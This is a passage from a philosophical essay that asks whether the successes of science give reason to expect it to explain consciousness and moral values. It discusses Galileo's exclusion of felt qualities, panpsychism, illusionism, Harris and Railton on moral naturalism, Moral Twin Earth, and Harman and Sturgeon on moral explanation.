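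He went further in his 2012 book *Mind and Cosmos*, where he added the history. Nagel (2013), in *The Core of ‘Mind and Cosmos’*, his newspaper summary of the book, says that the scientific revolution depended on "a crucial limiting step", which was to subtract consciousness, meaning and purpose from the physical world as an object of study. A physical description of an organism can therefore cover its structure and behaviour but not how things are from its point of view. He infers that the theory of evolution is incomplete too, since evolution produced conscious animals. Nagel doesn't believe in God and doesn't want to hand the problem to theologians. He wants scientists to develop theories "of a different type from any we have seen so far", which would explain minds as part of the natural order. (He makes a parallel case about value.)

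In *The Evolution of the Soul*, the philosopher Richard Swinburne (1986) applies the argument to heat, which physicalists like to use as the model of a successful reduction. Heat as people first thought of it included the warmth they feel. Physicists separated the motion of molecules from the sensation it causes, and explained only the motion. This method works for the temperature of a gas, but it can't explain the sensation, because the sensation is what it leaves out. Swinburne, a dualist who believes in souls, concludes that the success of physics and chemistry has made it apparently impossible to bring the mind into the same theory.

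He is right about heat, and this removes the most popular analogy for a reduction of pain. But he overreaches in saying that *all* reductions between very different sciences worked this way. Biologists who explained heredity did not have to move any felt quality out of the cell and into an observer, because nobody thought heredity had one. That case supports only the weaker claim that biologists succeeded with something that was never a felt quality.

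Feser (2013) compares this history to cleaning a house by sweeping all the dirt under one rug. The sweeper is told that this method can't remove the dirt under the rug, and replies that it has worked in every other room, so it's only a matter of time. The reply is absurd because the method put the dirt there. Feser thinks physicalists who appeal to past success make the same mistake, because they first define matter as lacking colour, sound and purpose and then expect to explain these in terms of matter. The comparison shows why the record could be irrelevant. It would prove that such an explanation is impossible only if scientists had no other method, which is what the two sides dispute.

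In *Problems for Goff's panpsychism*, Feser (2022) also repeats an argument of the early modern philosophers Ralph Cudworth and Nicolas Malebranche. If colours as people see them don't exist in matter, they don't exist in the brain, which is matter. They do exist in the mind, so the mind isn't the brain. Smart would object to saying that colours "exist" in the mind. Someone who sees a red apple has an experience of red, but nothing in them need be red, just as a thought about Paris needn't contain streets. If so, the argument needs the separate claim that the experience itself has a quality no brain process could have.

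Feser rejects both this dualism and the division that led to it. He would go back to Aristotle's view, on which the apple itself is red in the way it looks. On that view, physics is like a pen-and-ink sketch of a face, which is accurate but leaves most of the face out.

Goff agrees that science left out sensory qualities, but he denies that the apple itself is red. In *Are Roses Really Red?* (Conscience and Consciousness, 2022), he says he has to account for the redness in his experience but not the redness of a rose, which he thinks is no more real than the Loch Ness monster. He also draws on Bertrand Russell and the physicist Arthur Eddington, who argued in the 1920s that physics describes what matter does and not what it is. For example, physics defines an electron's mass as its tendency to attract other masses and resist acceleration, and its charge as its tendency to attract and repel.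 Similarly, someone can know how a chess king moves without knowing whether it's made of wood or plastic. Goff proposes that matter, in itself, consists of simple forms of consciousness. This is a kind of panpsychism, and it leads him to call for a "post-Galilean" science that treats experience as data alongside what instruments record.

It is unclear what kind of science this would be. Chalmers takes as his model Maxwell's addition of electromagnetic fields, which led to predictions that Heinrich Hertz confirmed by producing radio waves. But in a later essay on the APA Blog, *The Mystery of Consciousness Shows There May Be a Limit*, Goff writes that no experiment can decide between physicalism, panpsychism and dualism, because supporters of each can interpret any correlation between brain and experience in its terms, so philosophers have to choose by simplicity and coherence. He thinks that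 simplicity counts against dualism but doesn't decide between the other two, and he rejects physicalism because he thinks it is incoherent. His proposal is therefore an interpretation of existing science, and its success may make no difference to experiments.

### Third-person methods and first-person facts

Nagel thinks the method can't be extended, for a reason that doesn't depend on the history. The philosopher Brie Gertler explains it in *Dualism*. A method is objective if different researchers could use it on the same phenomenon and get the same results. Introspection isn't objective, since only the person who has a tickle can introspect it. A brain scan might one day reveal that someone is feeling a tickle, but only because people in earlier scans had reported their tickles. People can understand photosynthesis without photosynthesising, but it seems they have to feel something to understand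 what feelings are like.

The philosopher Frank Jackson illustrated this in 1982 with Mary, an imaginary scientist who has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room and knows every physical fact about colour vision. If she learns something when she first sees red, then the physical facts were not all the facts. Gertler points out that this doesn't establish dualism. The argument shows at most that nobody could work out what red looks like from the physical facts. Those facts might still guarantee the experience, through a connection that people can't understand. Many physicalists hold this view. Dualists reply that no other explanation in science requires such a connection. For example, someone who knows how water molecules bond at different temperatures can see why an ice cube keeps its shape in a glass and lukewarm water doesn't.

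Two papers from 2026 restate the argument and draw opposite conclusions from it. Bradley Love's *Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation* (2026) argues that science is by nature third-personal, since any observer could in principle reproduce its findings, while felt experience is by nature first-personal. Love calls the hard problem a category error and thinks no theory or instrument will help, whether the question concerns people, fish or machines. His best evidence is that doctors have no biomarker for pain that can overrule a patient's report, which remains the standard for checking any biomarker.

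Love also proposes a test, but it can't distinguish good subjects for science from bad ones. He suggests that if replacing "consciousness" with "the meaning of life" makes a claim absurd, the claim may have been absurd already. He thinks integrated information theory fails this test because "the meaning of life as integrated information" is absurd. But "the meaning of life as the enzymatic breakdown of food" is just as absurd, and there is nothing wrong with the science of digestion. Love's main argument is better, but it rules out less than he says. If science may use patients' reports to study pain, it already uses first-person evidence, and the question is what it can build on that evidence.

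DeBrota and List (2026), in *Consciousness, Quantum Mechanics, and the Limits of Scientific Objectivism*, think the trouble also affects Chalmers. He would add felt qualities to the list of what the world contains, as Maxwell added fields, but the longer list still describes the world from nobody's point of view. Christian List gives the example "I am seeing a beige computer screen". This is a fact for him but not for his reader, whereas "Christian is seeing a beige computer screen" is a fact for everyone. If there really are first-personal facts, DeBrota and List argue, scientists have to give up part of the ordinary picture of one coherent world whose facts hold for everybody. Most philosophers deny that there are such facts and say that "I" only refers to Christian. Comparing "I" with "here" raises at least a difficulty for DeBrota and List, since "it is raining here" is true for some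 people and not others, and nobody thinks this makes meteorology incomplete.

### Optimism about science without physicalism

This argument doesn't require a low opinion of neuroscience. Gertler distinguishes empirical science in general from *physical* science, which explains things by the structure and behaviour of their parts. A naturalistic dualist such as Chalmers can therefore expect researchers to produce a complete map of which brain processes go with which experiences. Dualists and physicalists disagree over whether the brain processes alone make the experiences inevitable or a further law of nature connects them.

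Smart admitted that observation can't settle this, and Gertler explains why. Seeing a cat on a mat proves that cats can be on mats, but no number of observations proves that something could not have been otherwise. Physicalists therefore need an argument that goes beyond the data, and Smart appealed to simplicity.

Gertler makes two objections to the argument that physicalism is more likely to be true because it is simpler. First, simplicity decides between theories that fit the data equally well, and dualists think that physicalism doesn't fit the data of introspection. Second, it is hard to show that simpler theories are more often true. Appealing to the success of science would be circular, because the reason for thinking that successful theories are true, and not merely useful, is that their truth is the simplest explanation of their success. But dualists should hesitate to rely on this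 second objection, because without some preference for simplicity nobody can reject Gosse's theory that God created the earth with fossils already in it. Goff needs the same preference to argue against dualism.

### Later science is free to change its methods

An obvious reply to the exclusion argument is that scientists today don't have to follow a restriction Galileo adopted in 1623, and that the origin of a method can't prove what its users will never do. Newton, Maxwell and others added mass, charge and force to his list of properties when they needed them. Psychologists, who avoided consciousness for much of the twentieth century, now study it routinely.

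This reply defeats any version of the argument that rests on the history alone, including the parable of the rug. It doesn't defeat Nagel's version, because everything physicists added after Galileo was another measurable quantity, defined by its effects. Scientists could add felt qualities as well, and Nagel, Chalmers and Goff would all welcome it. But that would extend science without reducing felt qualities to physical ones, so the reply defends the prospects of science but gives up physicalism.

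Smart's comparison with lightning gives physicalists a better reply. A description can leave out a feature of a thing even if the thing has no non-physical part. A physicist's account of a flash doesn't mention how it looks, yet the flash is an electric discharge. Likewise, if pain is a brain process, physiologists have been describing pain in their own vocabulary without mentioning how it feels. The comparison answers the charge that physics must have left out something non-physical, but it gives no reason to think that pain is a brain process. The successes of physics don't give one either, for the reasons in the four steps.

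### Measuring felt qualities

Scientists have also done more with felt qualities than the second step allows. In a colour-matching experiment, a person looks at a patch of light and adjusts a mixture of three other lights until the two look the same. People with normal vision agree so well that in 1931 an international commission used the settings of seventeen observers to define standard coordinates for colour. People also describe some reds as bluish and others as yellowish, but none as greenish. In the 1950s the psychologists Leo Hurvich and Dorothea Jameson used judgments like these to argue that the visual system treats red and green as opposites, and physiologists later found cells that respond in roughly this way. Galileo's remark that rapid waves make high notes was an early step in this field, called psychophysics.

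Goff is too quick to treat felt qualities as beyond mathematics, since psychophysicists can measure them. But they measure only how the qualities relate to one another. Gertler accepts that experience has this kind of structure but denies that the structure includes what red is like. Philosophers since Locke have imagined two people who sort and name everything alike, although one sees green where the other sees red.

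Colour science puts limits on this argument. The relations among colours aren't symmetrical: darkened yellow turns into brown, which looks like a different colour, while darkened blue still looks blue. A person with yellow and blue swapped could therefore be detected. Perhaps a full account of these relations would leave only one possible assignment of colours to brain states, which would make an inverted spectrum impossible. That would be a great success, and it would explain why a brain state produces one colour experience rather than another, but not why there is any experience at all. It would also rely on people's reports of their own experiences, so it couldn't show that scientists can do without first-person evidence.

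### Denying that anything was left out

The most radical reply is that science set nothing aside, because felt qualities as philosophers describe them don't exist. Dennett is the best-known defender of this view, called illusionism. He holds that people have states that lead them to tell colours apart and report them, but are mistaken in believing that there is also a private redness. In O'Grady's account, Dennett says that Mary would learn nothing on leaving her room. He says she would spot the trick if someone handed her a blue banana, because she would already know how each colour affects her nervous system.

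Nagel asks whom the illusion is supposed to fool, and the philosopher Raymond Tallis, in *Galileo’s Error by Philip Goff*, says that a person would have to be conscious to suffer from it. This objection is popular but not very good. An illusion here is a false belief about oneself, and illusionists explain beliefs by what beliefs do, so a creature without felt qualities could have one. A more serious difficulty is that the belief seems impossible to give up. Love observes that if the redness of red doesn't need explaining, it is hard to know what would. Illusionists answer that a good theory would predict that the belief is this hard to give up. If they can produce a theory that does so in detail, the exclusion argument fails at its second step, but so far they have mostly described what such a theory would have to do.

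Goff respects the position for its consistency. He is more critical of people in the middle, who accept that experience is a real datum and expect ordinary neuroscience to explain it. He thinks neuroscience will give them correlations that they will then need philosophy to explain. But he overlooks the physicalists who think an experience and its brain process are the same thing, and who therefore see no correlation between two things to explain.

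### Whether panpsychism explains more

Critics also object to what Goff puts in place of physicalism. Tallis agrees that physicalism fails but thinks panpsychism replaces one explanatory gap "with another at least as wide". If every particle has some simple experience, panpsychists must explain how trillions of these experiences make up one person's experience, and why this happens in brains and not in pebbles. Philosophers call this the combination problem. Goff hints that quantum entanglement may help, but Tallis notes that Goff can't say why only brains would use it. Why Evolution Is True's *Panpsychism* (2020) describes turning against the view because Goff's book seemed so untestable.

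Feser objects that brains are a tiny part of the matter in the universe, and the most complicated part, so they are a poor guide to what electrons are like. Goff also allows that whole organisms can have properties that don't come from their parts. Feser asks why consciousness can't be one of those, since there would then be no need to suppose that electrons are conscious. This seems to me the most damaging objection, and Goff's reply that one kind of inner nature is simpler than two is weak. But these objections are to panpsychism, Goff's proposed solution. Someone can reject it completely and still agree with him that successes such as lasers and moon landings are no evidence that science can explain consciousness.

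## Can science establish what is valuable?

Galileo had treated colours and tastes as effects that objects have on perceivers. A little over a century later, the Scottish philosopher David Hume treated right and wrong in much the same way in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), which also contains an early argument from past success. Its subtitle describes the book as an "attempt to introduce the experimental method of reasoning into moral subjects". By "moral subjects" Hume meant everything to do with the human mind and conduct, so the book covers belief and the passions as well as ethics.

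In the introduction, Hume explains why he expects the method to work. Thales founded Greek natural philosophy, and Socrates turned philosophy towards human life more than a century later. About as much time separated Francis Bacon from the recent English writers who had begun to study human nature by observation. Both times the science of people followed the science of nature, and Hume thought it could become as certain as any other science and much more useful. He saw one handicap, which was that people who put themselves in a situation to watch their own reactions disturb those reactions, whereas a physicist can simply put two bodies together and watch what happens. Students of human nature therefore have to collect their experiments from everyday life.

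The best-known obstacle to a science of values comes from Book III of the same work. Hume asks the reader to look for the vice in a wilful murder. The reader will find motives, passions and thoughts, but no further fact that is the vice, until they notice their own disapproval. Hume compares vice to heat and colour, which the new physics had placed in the mind, and regards his discovery as a similar advance. In the next paragraph he complains that writers on morals move without warning from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be. He says that "ought" expresses a new relation, and that these writers should explain how it can follow from others that are "entirely different from it".

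Hume saw no conflict between this and his subtitle. He used his method to explain why people approve and disapprove. On his account, they share one another's pleasures by sympathy, so they like character traits that tend to benefit mankind. He also thought that explaining the feeling was enough to explain the virtue or vice. Someone who believes that murder would be wrong even if everybody enjoyed the thought of it will think he left something out.

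### Wilson's biology of ethics

The biologist Edward O. Wilson wanted to go further than Hume. In the last chapter of *Sociobiology* (1975), he suggested that it might be time to take ethics away from philosophers for a while and give it to biologists. In *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science* (1986), Wilson and the philosopher Michael Ruse argue for this partly on the grounds that each new advance in biology and the brain sciences has strengthened the naturalistic approach to ethics. They expect researchers eventually to understand the sources of moral reasoning. People could then use what they know about moral feeling to work out generally accepted rules of conduct. In *Consilience* (1998), which argues for the unity of all knowledge, Wilson called ethics a "blank space on the scientific map". The theologian Stephen Pope, who quotes the phrase, objects that Wilson takes morality to be open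 to the same kind of study as the objects of biology, which is the uniformity assumption again.

Wilson (1998), in *The Biological Basis of Morality*, distinguishes transcendentalists, who think moral rules exist outside the human mind, from empiricists, who think people made them. He expects accumulating evidence to show that the empiricists are right. He argues that natural selection can favour co-operation, because helping relatives spreads the genes they share with the helper and helping others often brings help in return. Genes that incline people to co-operate would then have spread and produced moral feelings, which societies turned into rules. Wilson therefore defines "ought" as shorthand for what a society first chose, or was forced, to do and later codified.

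The definition is hard to accept. Many societies chose slavery and wrote it into law, so an abolitionist in one of them who said that slavery ought to end would have been wrong by definition. The philosopher Torin Alter makes a similar objection with an invented history in which torturing children for fun helped people to survive. In Alter's *E.O. Wilson on the Foundations of Ethics* (2000), he adds that explaining where a belief came from does not settle whether it is justified. Wilson himself accepted this about religion. He wrote that a biological account of religious belief would not by itself show the belief to be untrue, but he didn't apply the same caution to ethics. (Ruse and Wilson also say that genes deceive people into thinking that morality is objective, which would be explaining moral truths away.)

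### Harris and well-being

Sam Harris's *The Moral Landscape* (2010) has a better starting point, because it doesn't take its standard from evolution. Harris points out that anyone who wears glasses or sunscreen has already chosen not to live with only what their genes gave them. He thinks questions about values are questions about the well-being of conscious creatures. Since well-being depends entirely on events in the world and states of the brain, he argues, there must be scientific truths about it. He pictures a landscape in which height represents well-being, and different customs and laws move people up or down. It may have many peaks, just as there are many healthy diets, but some ways of living are still harmful, as poison is. He calls morality an "undeveloped branch of science" and thinks science will inevitably come to cover life's deepest questions.

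Much of this is right and useful. Harris's example is corporal punishment, which was legal in the schools of twenty-one American states when he wrote. Many people who defend beating schoolchildren believe that it improves them, and Harris cites research finding that it leads to more violence. This gives those defenders a reason to change their minds without anyone first having to solve a problem in philosophy. But it gives no such reason to someone who thinks God commanded the practice whatever its effects.

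Harris also overestimates what follows from the dependence of well-being on the brain. Moore, the best-known opponent of ethical naturalism, would have agreed that natural facts determine which things are good. But as Justin Tiehen's survey *Physicalism* (2018) explains, he still thought goodness was a non-natural property. Two people with identical brains in identical circumstances would be equally well off, but this doesn't show that well-being is all that matters.

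Harris compares two lives to support his claim that only well-being matters. In one, a widow flees through the jungle from the men who made her son murder her daughter. In the other, a rich and happily married philanthropist spends a billion dollars on poor children. Everyone can see that the second life is better, but the philosopher James Lenman notes that such comparisons show at most that well-being is *one* of the things worth valuing. He points out in *Science, Ethics and Observation* (2013) that W.D. Ross used the same method more carefully and found other things worth valuing as well.

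Even someone who agrees that only well-being matters will need answers that no measurement provides. Suppose neuroscientists could score each person's well-being on a scale, and compare:

- a world of 10 billion people who each score 80, with a total of 800 billion;
- a world of 1,000 billion people who each score 1, with a total of 1,000 billion.

The larger world is better if we judge by total well-being and far worse if we judge by the average, and more accurate brain scans wouldn't tell anyone which to use. The philosopher Derek Parfit called the judgment that the larger world is better the Repugnant Conclusion. In a 2014 reply to critics, *Clarifying the Moral Landscape*, Harris compares such puzzles to Zeno's paradoxes. But people could check Zeno's conclusions by watching runners, and nobody can check which of the two worlds is better by looking.

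The same reply makes the thesis much weaker than the book's subtitle, *How Science Can Determine Human Values*. Harris says that by "science" he means our best effort to understand reality at every level, and his example is a plumber tracing a leak. On that definition, careful moral philosophy is science too, and few people would object to the thesis. But then the successes of physics and biology no longer support it, because they are successes of something much narrower. Stoljar's objection to defining "physical" to cover whatever physicists might one day add applies here too.

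Ryan Born, who won a contest for the best essay against Harris's book, objected that science cannot show that well-being is good. Harris answers that physicists can't prove the value of logic or evidence either. He is right that every science starts from some values. But valuing evidence doesn't tell a physicist in advance whether the earth moves, whereas accepting that only well-being matters settles many ethical questions in advance, including whether it can ever be right to punish an innocent person for the general good.

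### Goodness as a natural property

Since the 1980s, several philosophers have offered a more careful version, in which researchers discover what goodness is much as chemists discovered what water is. One of them, Richard Boyd, holds that "good" refers to a cluster of things that satisfy human needs, such as friendship, co-operation, control over one's life, and physical health. They form one kind because each tends to support the others. For instance, friends help each other through illness, and healthy people find it easier to keep up friendships. Boyd calls this mutual support homeostasis, after the processes that keep the body stable.

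On this view, people can talk about goodness for centuries while being wrong about what it is, as they did with water. Boyd argues that a chemist's hunches deserve attention because the chemist has trained for years on well-tested theory, and that moral intuitions deserve attention only if something tests them too. He says observation plays the same part in ethics as it does in science, an answer Lenman calls bold. Observers can find out whether the items in the cluster support one another, but it is less obvious how they could observe that goodness consists of the cluster.

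Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) gives the most detailed version. It begins with what is good for a single person, before turning to morality. Railton's example, which the blog Atheist Ethicist (2016) follows through the paper's argument, is Lonnie, a tourist who feels ill abroad and longs for a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse, whereas water or another clear drink would help.

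Railton then imagines Lonnie-Plus, who is Lonnie with full knowledge of his body and situation and no faults in his reasoning. Lonnie-Plus would want the actual Lonnie to want clear liquids. In Railton's account, this makes clear liquids good for Lonnie. That they are good for him is a fact about dehydration and about Lonnie, and it would be true even if he never learned it.

The fact also affects what Lonnie comes to want. In Atheist Ethicist's retelling, he happens to drink clear liquids, such as a local lime soda, on later trips and feels better each time. Eventually he wants them when he feels ill and no longer likes milk. Lonnie's good helps explain how his desires changed, which is why Railton thinks it belongs in an empirical theory. Railton extends the account to morality by asking what people would rationally approve of if they knew all the relevant facts and gave equal weight to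 the interests of everyone affected.

The account works very well for Lonnie, but his is an easy case because he already wants to feel better and lacks only information. Zhuang (2025) argues that Railton has trouble with things that are good for someone in themselves, because the account either fails to explain why they give the person a reason to act or becomes circular. Extending the account to morality raises a further question, since Lonnie-Plus could be as selfish as Lonnie. The instruction to count everyone's interests equally comes from Railton's understanding of what morality is, which is a good one, and not from physiology.

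### What the is-ought gap rules out

Hume's gap between facts and values rules out less than people often suppose. Nobody can deduce that doctors ought to prescribe a drug from the fact that it relieves pain without adding a premise, such as that doctors ought to relieve pain. But nobody can deduce a conclusion about hydrogen from premises that mention only rain and rivers, either. Chemists connected water to hydrogen by finding that the identity of water with H₂O explained what they observed. The gap therefore defeats Wilson if he hoped to derive rules from biology alone, but not Railton, who says he doesn't expect to connect facts and values by proof.

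Another argument in Book III is a greater threat to Railton's view. Hume says that morality moves people to act and reason alone never does, so moral distinctions can't be conclusions of reason. Railton takes the underlying idea to be that any moral facts would give every rational being a reason to act, whatever that being wanted. He rejects this idea using Hume's "sensible knave", who cheats when it benefits him. The knave can agree that his attitude is unjust and add, "But what is that to me?" He fully understands what injustice is, just as someone can understand what wealth is without wanting any.

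Railton's realism answers Hume, but it allows that a contented sadist may have no reason to stop being cruel. Some people think that if cruelty is wrong, even the sadist has a reason to stop, and Railton grants that critics may find that his realism doesn't make morality serious enough. Harris accepts something similar when he writes that there need be no imperative to be good.

### The open question and the example of water

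G.E. Moore published the classic argument against identifying goodness with a natural property in *Principia Ethica* (1903). *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* sets out the steps roughly as follows:

1. If "good" meant the same as "pleasant", nobody who knew both words could wonder whether pleasant things are good, just as nobody who knows the word "bachelor" can wonder whether bachelors are unmarried.
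2. People can wonder about this, and about any other natural property put in the place of pleasantness.
3. So "good" does not mean the same as any natural description.
4. If "good" does not mean the same as any natural description, goodness is not a natural property.
5. So goodness is not a natural property.

Boyd and his allies reject the fourth step. In 1700, people who knew what "water" meant could still have wondered whether it was a compound of hydrogen and oxygen. The question was open even though the answer was yes. Smart's comparison of sensations with lightning relies on the same point. Boyd and his allies have a good reply, and Moore's argument fails as a proof.

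Harris replies that it makes sense to ask whether pleasure is good, but not whether maximising well-being is good. A post on the Oxford ethics blog, *Sam Harris, the Naturalistic Fallacy, and the Slipperiness of "Well-Being"*, objects that he relies on a slippery word, and its meaning is unclear in this reply. If "well-being" means something a neuroscientist could measure, people do ask whether maximising it would always be good. If it means whatever makes a life worth living, the question may make no sense, but then someone has to decide what makes a life worth living before the neuroscientist can start.

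### Moral Twin Earth

The comparison with water raises another objection. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is exactly like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes is a different compound, XYZ. The inhabitants call it "water". An Earth chemist who says "water is H₂O" does not contradict a Twin Earth chemist who says "water is XYZ", because each uses "water" for the liquid on their own planet.

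In the early 1990s Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons applied this to ethics. Suppose that the use of "right" on Earth is regulated by whether an act makes people better off overall. On Moral Twin Earth, people feel more guilt and less sympathy, and their use of "right" is regulated by whether an act follows certain rules. A visitor from Earth says it is right to tell a lie that will spare a friend great misery, and the host says it isn't. If "right" worked like "water", both would be correct and they wouldn't be disagreeing. But they seem to disagree, and they would argue if they had to decide together whether to tell the lie.

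Boyd can explain moral disagreement on Earth, since people in one community can have different theories of whatever their shared word refers to. It is harder for him to explain disagreement between two communities whose words track different things. Philosophers still dispute how much the case proves. Väyrynen argues in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* that naturalists can get round it. Geirsson, in *Moral Twin-Earth and Semantic Moral Realism* (2005), thinks that Horgan and Timmons's argument fails, but that the theory they attack is untenable anyway. A naturalist could also say that the visitor and the host really do mean different things and disagree only over what to do. That is consistent, but then neither of them can settle what to do by finding out what their own word refers to.

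The objection is weaker against Railton, because his definition of rightness would apply on both planets, and the hosts would be mistaken if their rules served their interests badly. But if the definition applies regardless of what regulates a community's use of the word, nobody discovered it the way chemists discovered what water is. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord argues more generally in *Good on Twin Earth* that people revise their views of what is good or just by changing their moral theory, and that scientific findings matter to this only where the moral theory makes them relevant.

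### Parfit on heat

In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit argues that facts about what people ought to do, or have reason to do, are too different from natural facts to be identical with them. Without further support, this claim is weak, because people might once have said the same of lightning and electricity. Churchland would call it another argument from what one can't imagine.

Parfit has a better argument about heat, the naturalists' favourite example. Before the kinetic theory, people used "heat" for the property, whatever it was, that melts solids, turns liquids into gas and causes a certain sensation. The concept had a gap, which physicists filled by discovering that this property is molecular motion. Parfit thinks the concept of what one ought to do has no such gap.

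Derek Parfit asks the reader to imagine being trapped on an upper floor of a burning hotel, afraid of heights, with a canal below. The thought "I ought to jump" seems to mean more than that jumping would best satisfy one's informed desires, because someone could know that it would and still be asking what to do.

A naturalist can reply that people often think of one fact in two ways. The physicist Ernst Mach once got on a bus, saw a man getting on at the other end and thought him a shabby schoolmaster, before realising that he was looking into a mirror. "That man is shabby" and "I am shabby" were about the same man, but only the second thought would have led Mach to buy better clothes. Perhaps "I ought to jump" likewise differs from the natural description only in how it moves people. This shows that goodness and well-being could be the same thing, but physicists accepted that heat is molecular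 motion because it let them explain and predict a great deal, such as how the pressure of a gas rises with temperature. It is hard to name anything that psychologists could predict better by assuming that well-being is the same thing as goodness.

### Williams on agreement

Bernard Williams turned this point about explanation into a general contrast between science and ethics in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). When scientists agree, the best explanation can be that their answer represents how things are. Geologists in many countries came to accept that continents move because continents do move, and the evidence was available to all of them.

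Williams accepted that people might come to agree completely about ethics. But he thought the explanation would be something such as a shared upbringing or shared human needs, and wouldn't include their being guided by the moral truth. He made an exception for words like "cruel" and "cowardly", which describe as well as evaluate. People who share such a word can apply it correctly and know that they have. But he denied that everyone could be led in this way to general conclusions about how to live.

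Realists reply that moral facts do help explain what people believe. The philosopher Nicholas Sturgeon suggested that opposition to slavery grew when and where it did partly because slavery in the Americas was worse than earlier forms. Railton proposes a mechanism similar to Lonnie's, in which a society that ignores some members' interests tends to produce discontent and unrest, which push its rules towards taking those interests into account. He thinks this helps explain why moral codes have come to protect more people, and why nearly all restrict violence and theft.

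Railton's mechanism is plausible, but it responds to power as well as to injustice. Slaves can revolt, but farm animals and future people cannot, so agreement that grew out of unrest would tend to leave out those who can't revolt. A critic can also explain the change without moral words, by saying that planters ignored the interests of slaves, slaves resisted, and others came to sympathise with them. Saying that injustice caused the change adds to this explanation only if injustice is the same as ignoring people's interests. The reply to Williams therefore depends on that identification, which Moore's successors dispute.

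Other realists, including Parfit, compare ethics with mathematics. Numbers don't cause mathematicians to agree, yet there are mathematical truths, which people find by reasoning. If the comparison is good, Williams's test is too strict and there may be moral truths. But people would find them by thinking about moral questions, not by experiment, so realists of this kind can't use the success of the empirical sciences to support their view.

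### Which step fails

Danaher's version of the argument from past success includes the premise that the subject in question needs an explanation. This premise fails for normative questions, because someone deciding what to do isn't looking for the cause of anything. Science's record is also irrelevant here, because the theories of electromagnetism and natural selection replaced explanations that appealed to spirits and vital forces. They did not replace moral arguments, which were never attempts to explain magnets or species.

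Boyd and Railton have the best chance of showing that science's past success justifies expecting it to explain values. If goodness is a natural property with causes and effects, it needs explaining as much as heat does, and scientists' past success is a reason to expect that they could explain it. But this argument first requires identifying goodness with a natural property, and there is no recorded case of researchers establishing what is valuable without assuming that something was. Medicine comes closest, but doctors who found out what keeps people healthy didn't need to discover that health is worth having, because their patients already wanted it. Similarly, evidence that fish feel pain gives an angler a reason to stop fishing only if a fish's pain matters, and physiologists can't find that out by studying its nerves.

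## Does science explain values away?

Some philosophers and biologists expect science to discredit belief in moral facts, as it discredited belief in demons. They think it will explain, without mentioning any moral facts, why people believe that some things are good and others wrong, but won't establish what is valuable.

### Harman's cat and proton

In *Ethics and observation*, the philosopher Gilbert Harman (1977) asked whether anyone can test a moral principle against the world, as physicists test their theories. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber, a device that makes the tracks of charged particles visible, and thinks, "There goes a proton." Someone else turns a corner, sees children pour petrol on a cat and set it alight, and thinks at once that this is wrong. Neither reasons their way to the judgement, and both rely on things they already believe. Up to this point, Harman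 sees no difference between science and ethics.

The best explanation of the physicist's thought includes a proton, which caused the trail the physicist saw. If training alone could explain the thought equally well, the thought would be no evidence of a proton. To explain the passer-by's thought, we need the children, the cat, the fire and the passer-by's moral outlook, but apparently not the wrongness of what the children did. Harman also considers children who burn the cat because it is wrong. He answers that their *belief* that it is wrong moves them.

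His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People have evidence for facts of some kind only if those facts help to explain what someone observes, or reduce to facts that do.
2. Moral facts don't help to explain what anyone observes, or why anyone makes a moral judgement.
3. Nobody has shown precisely how moral facts reduce to facts that do.
4. So it is doubtful whether anyone has evidence for moral facts.

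The average American never causes anything, but the clause about reduction in the first step covers this case, because statisticians can define the average American in terms of real ones. Colours are harder, because nobody can say exactly which physical facts they reduce to. But people still mention colours in their explanations, for instance when they say that something looks green because it is yellow and the light is blue. Harman thinks that mentioning actual wrongness doesn't help explain things in this way. Numbers don't affect anyone's eyes either, but physicists need mathematics to explain what they see.

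Harman wrote only that "Nihilism remains a possibility", where nihilism is the view that there are no moral facts. He also described a moderate version of nihilism, on which moral judgements express feelings or commands. On that version, expecting moral judgements to explain observations is like expecting the word "Alas!" to explain them.

### Sturgeon and the test of what would have happened

Nicholas Sturgeon, who thought that the evil of slavery had helped to cause the movement against it, replied that people explain things by moral facts all the time. MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* (2009) describes his test. If a fact is irrelevant to why something happened, the thing would have happened without it. If Hitler had not been morally depraved, he would have had a different character, so he would not have ordered the extermination of the Jews, and people today would not judge him depraved.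 Likewise, if the children had been doing nothing wrong, they would not have been burning a cat, and the passer-by would not have judged their action wrong.

Harman could ask for a stricter comparison that keeps Hitler's hatreds and the cat's pain exactly as they were and removes only the depravity and the wrongness. People would then presumably make the same judgements as before. Sturgeon accepts this but says the physicist is no better off, because someone whose theory of protons was badly wrong would still look at the trail and think "proton". So moral facts and protons both pass the original test and fail the stricter one.

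The first test is too easy to pass. Suppose a bridge collapses under a lorry that weighs more than the law allows. If the lorry had been legal, it would have been lighter and the bridge would have held, so the lorry's illegality passes the test. But the bridge collapsed because of the lorry's weight, not its illegality. Likewise, Hitler's hatred and paranoia might fully explain what he did, and his depravity might add nothing to the explanation. Sturgeon can avoid this problem by saying that depravity *is* a character of that kind, but that returns to the disputed claim that moral properties are identical to natural ones.

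His claim about the second test is also doubtful. A physicist with a badly wrong theory of protons would eventually find out, because the theory also implies how sharply the track bends in a magnetic field, and other instruments would give conflicting results. It is hard to think of an experiment that would expose false basic moral assumptions in this way. Sturgeon was too harsh when he complained, as Cline reports in *Moral Explanations, Thick and Thin*, that Harman's contrast would convince only people who were already moral sceptics. Harman is right that psychologists can explain moral judgements without adding moral facts. But this makes moral facts doubtful only if the first step of his argument is true, and nothing he says about cats or protons supports that step.

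### An illusion produced by evolution

Harman said little about where the passer-by's moral outlook came from. Ruse and Wilson tried to explain it by what they call epigenetic rules, inborn biases that make people learn some things more readily than others. Their best example is incest. Most people avoid sex with their brothers and sisters, although few societies have known that inbreeding harms the children. The avoidance comes from living closely together until about age six. Unrelated children who grew up together on Israeli kibbutzim did not form strong sexual bonds later, and neither did children in Chinese households that raised a son's future wife alongside him, even when the adults encouraged them to marry. Many societies then turned this inhibition into a moral rule.

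Ruse and Wilson hold that people co-operate better if they are "deceived by their genes" into thinking that morality is objective. They give two reasons for calling this a deception. First, people would think about right and wrong exactly as they do now even if there were no moral truths outside the human mind. Second, a species that evolved differently might feel certain that cannibalism and killing one's parents are right, and Ruse and Wilson ask why any external moral truths should match human feelings and not those of the other species. They don't want anyone to give up morality. They argue that individuals can't choose a code to suit themselves, because the whole species shares these evolved biases, and that moral feelings keep their force even for people who know where the feelings came from.

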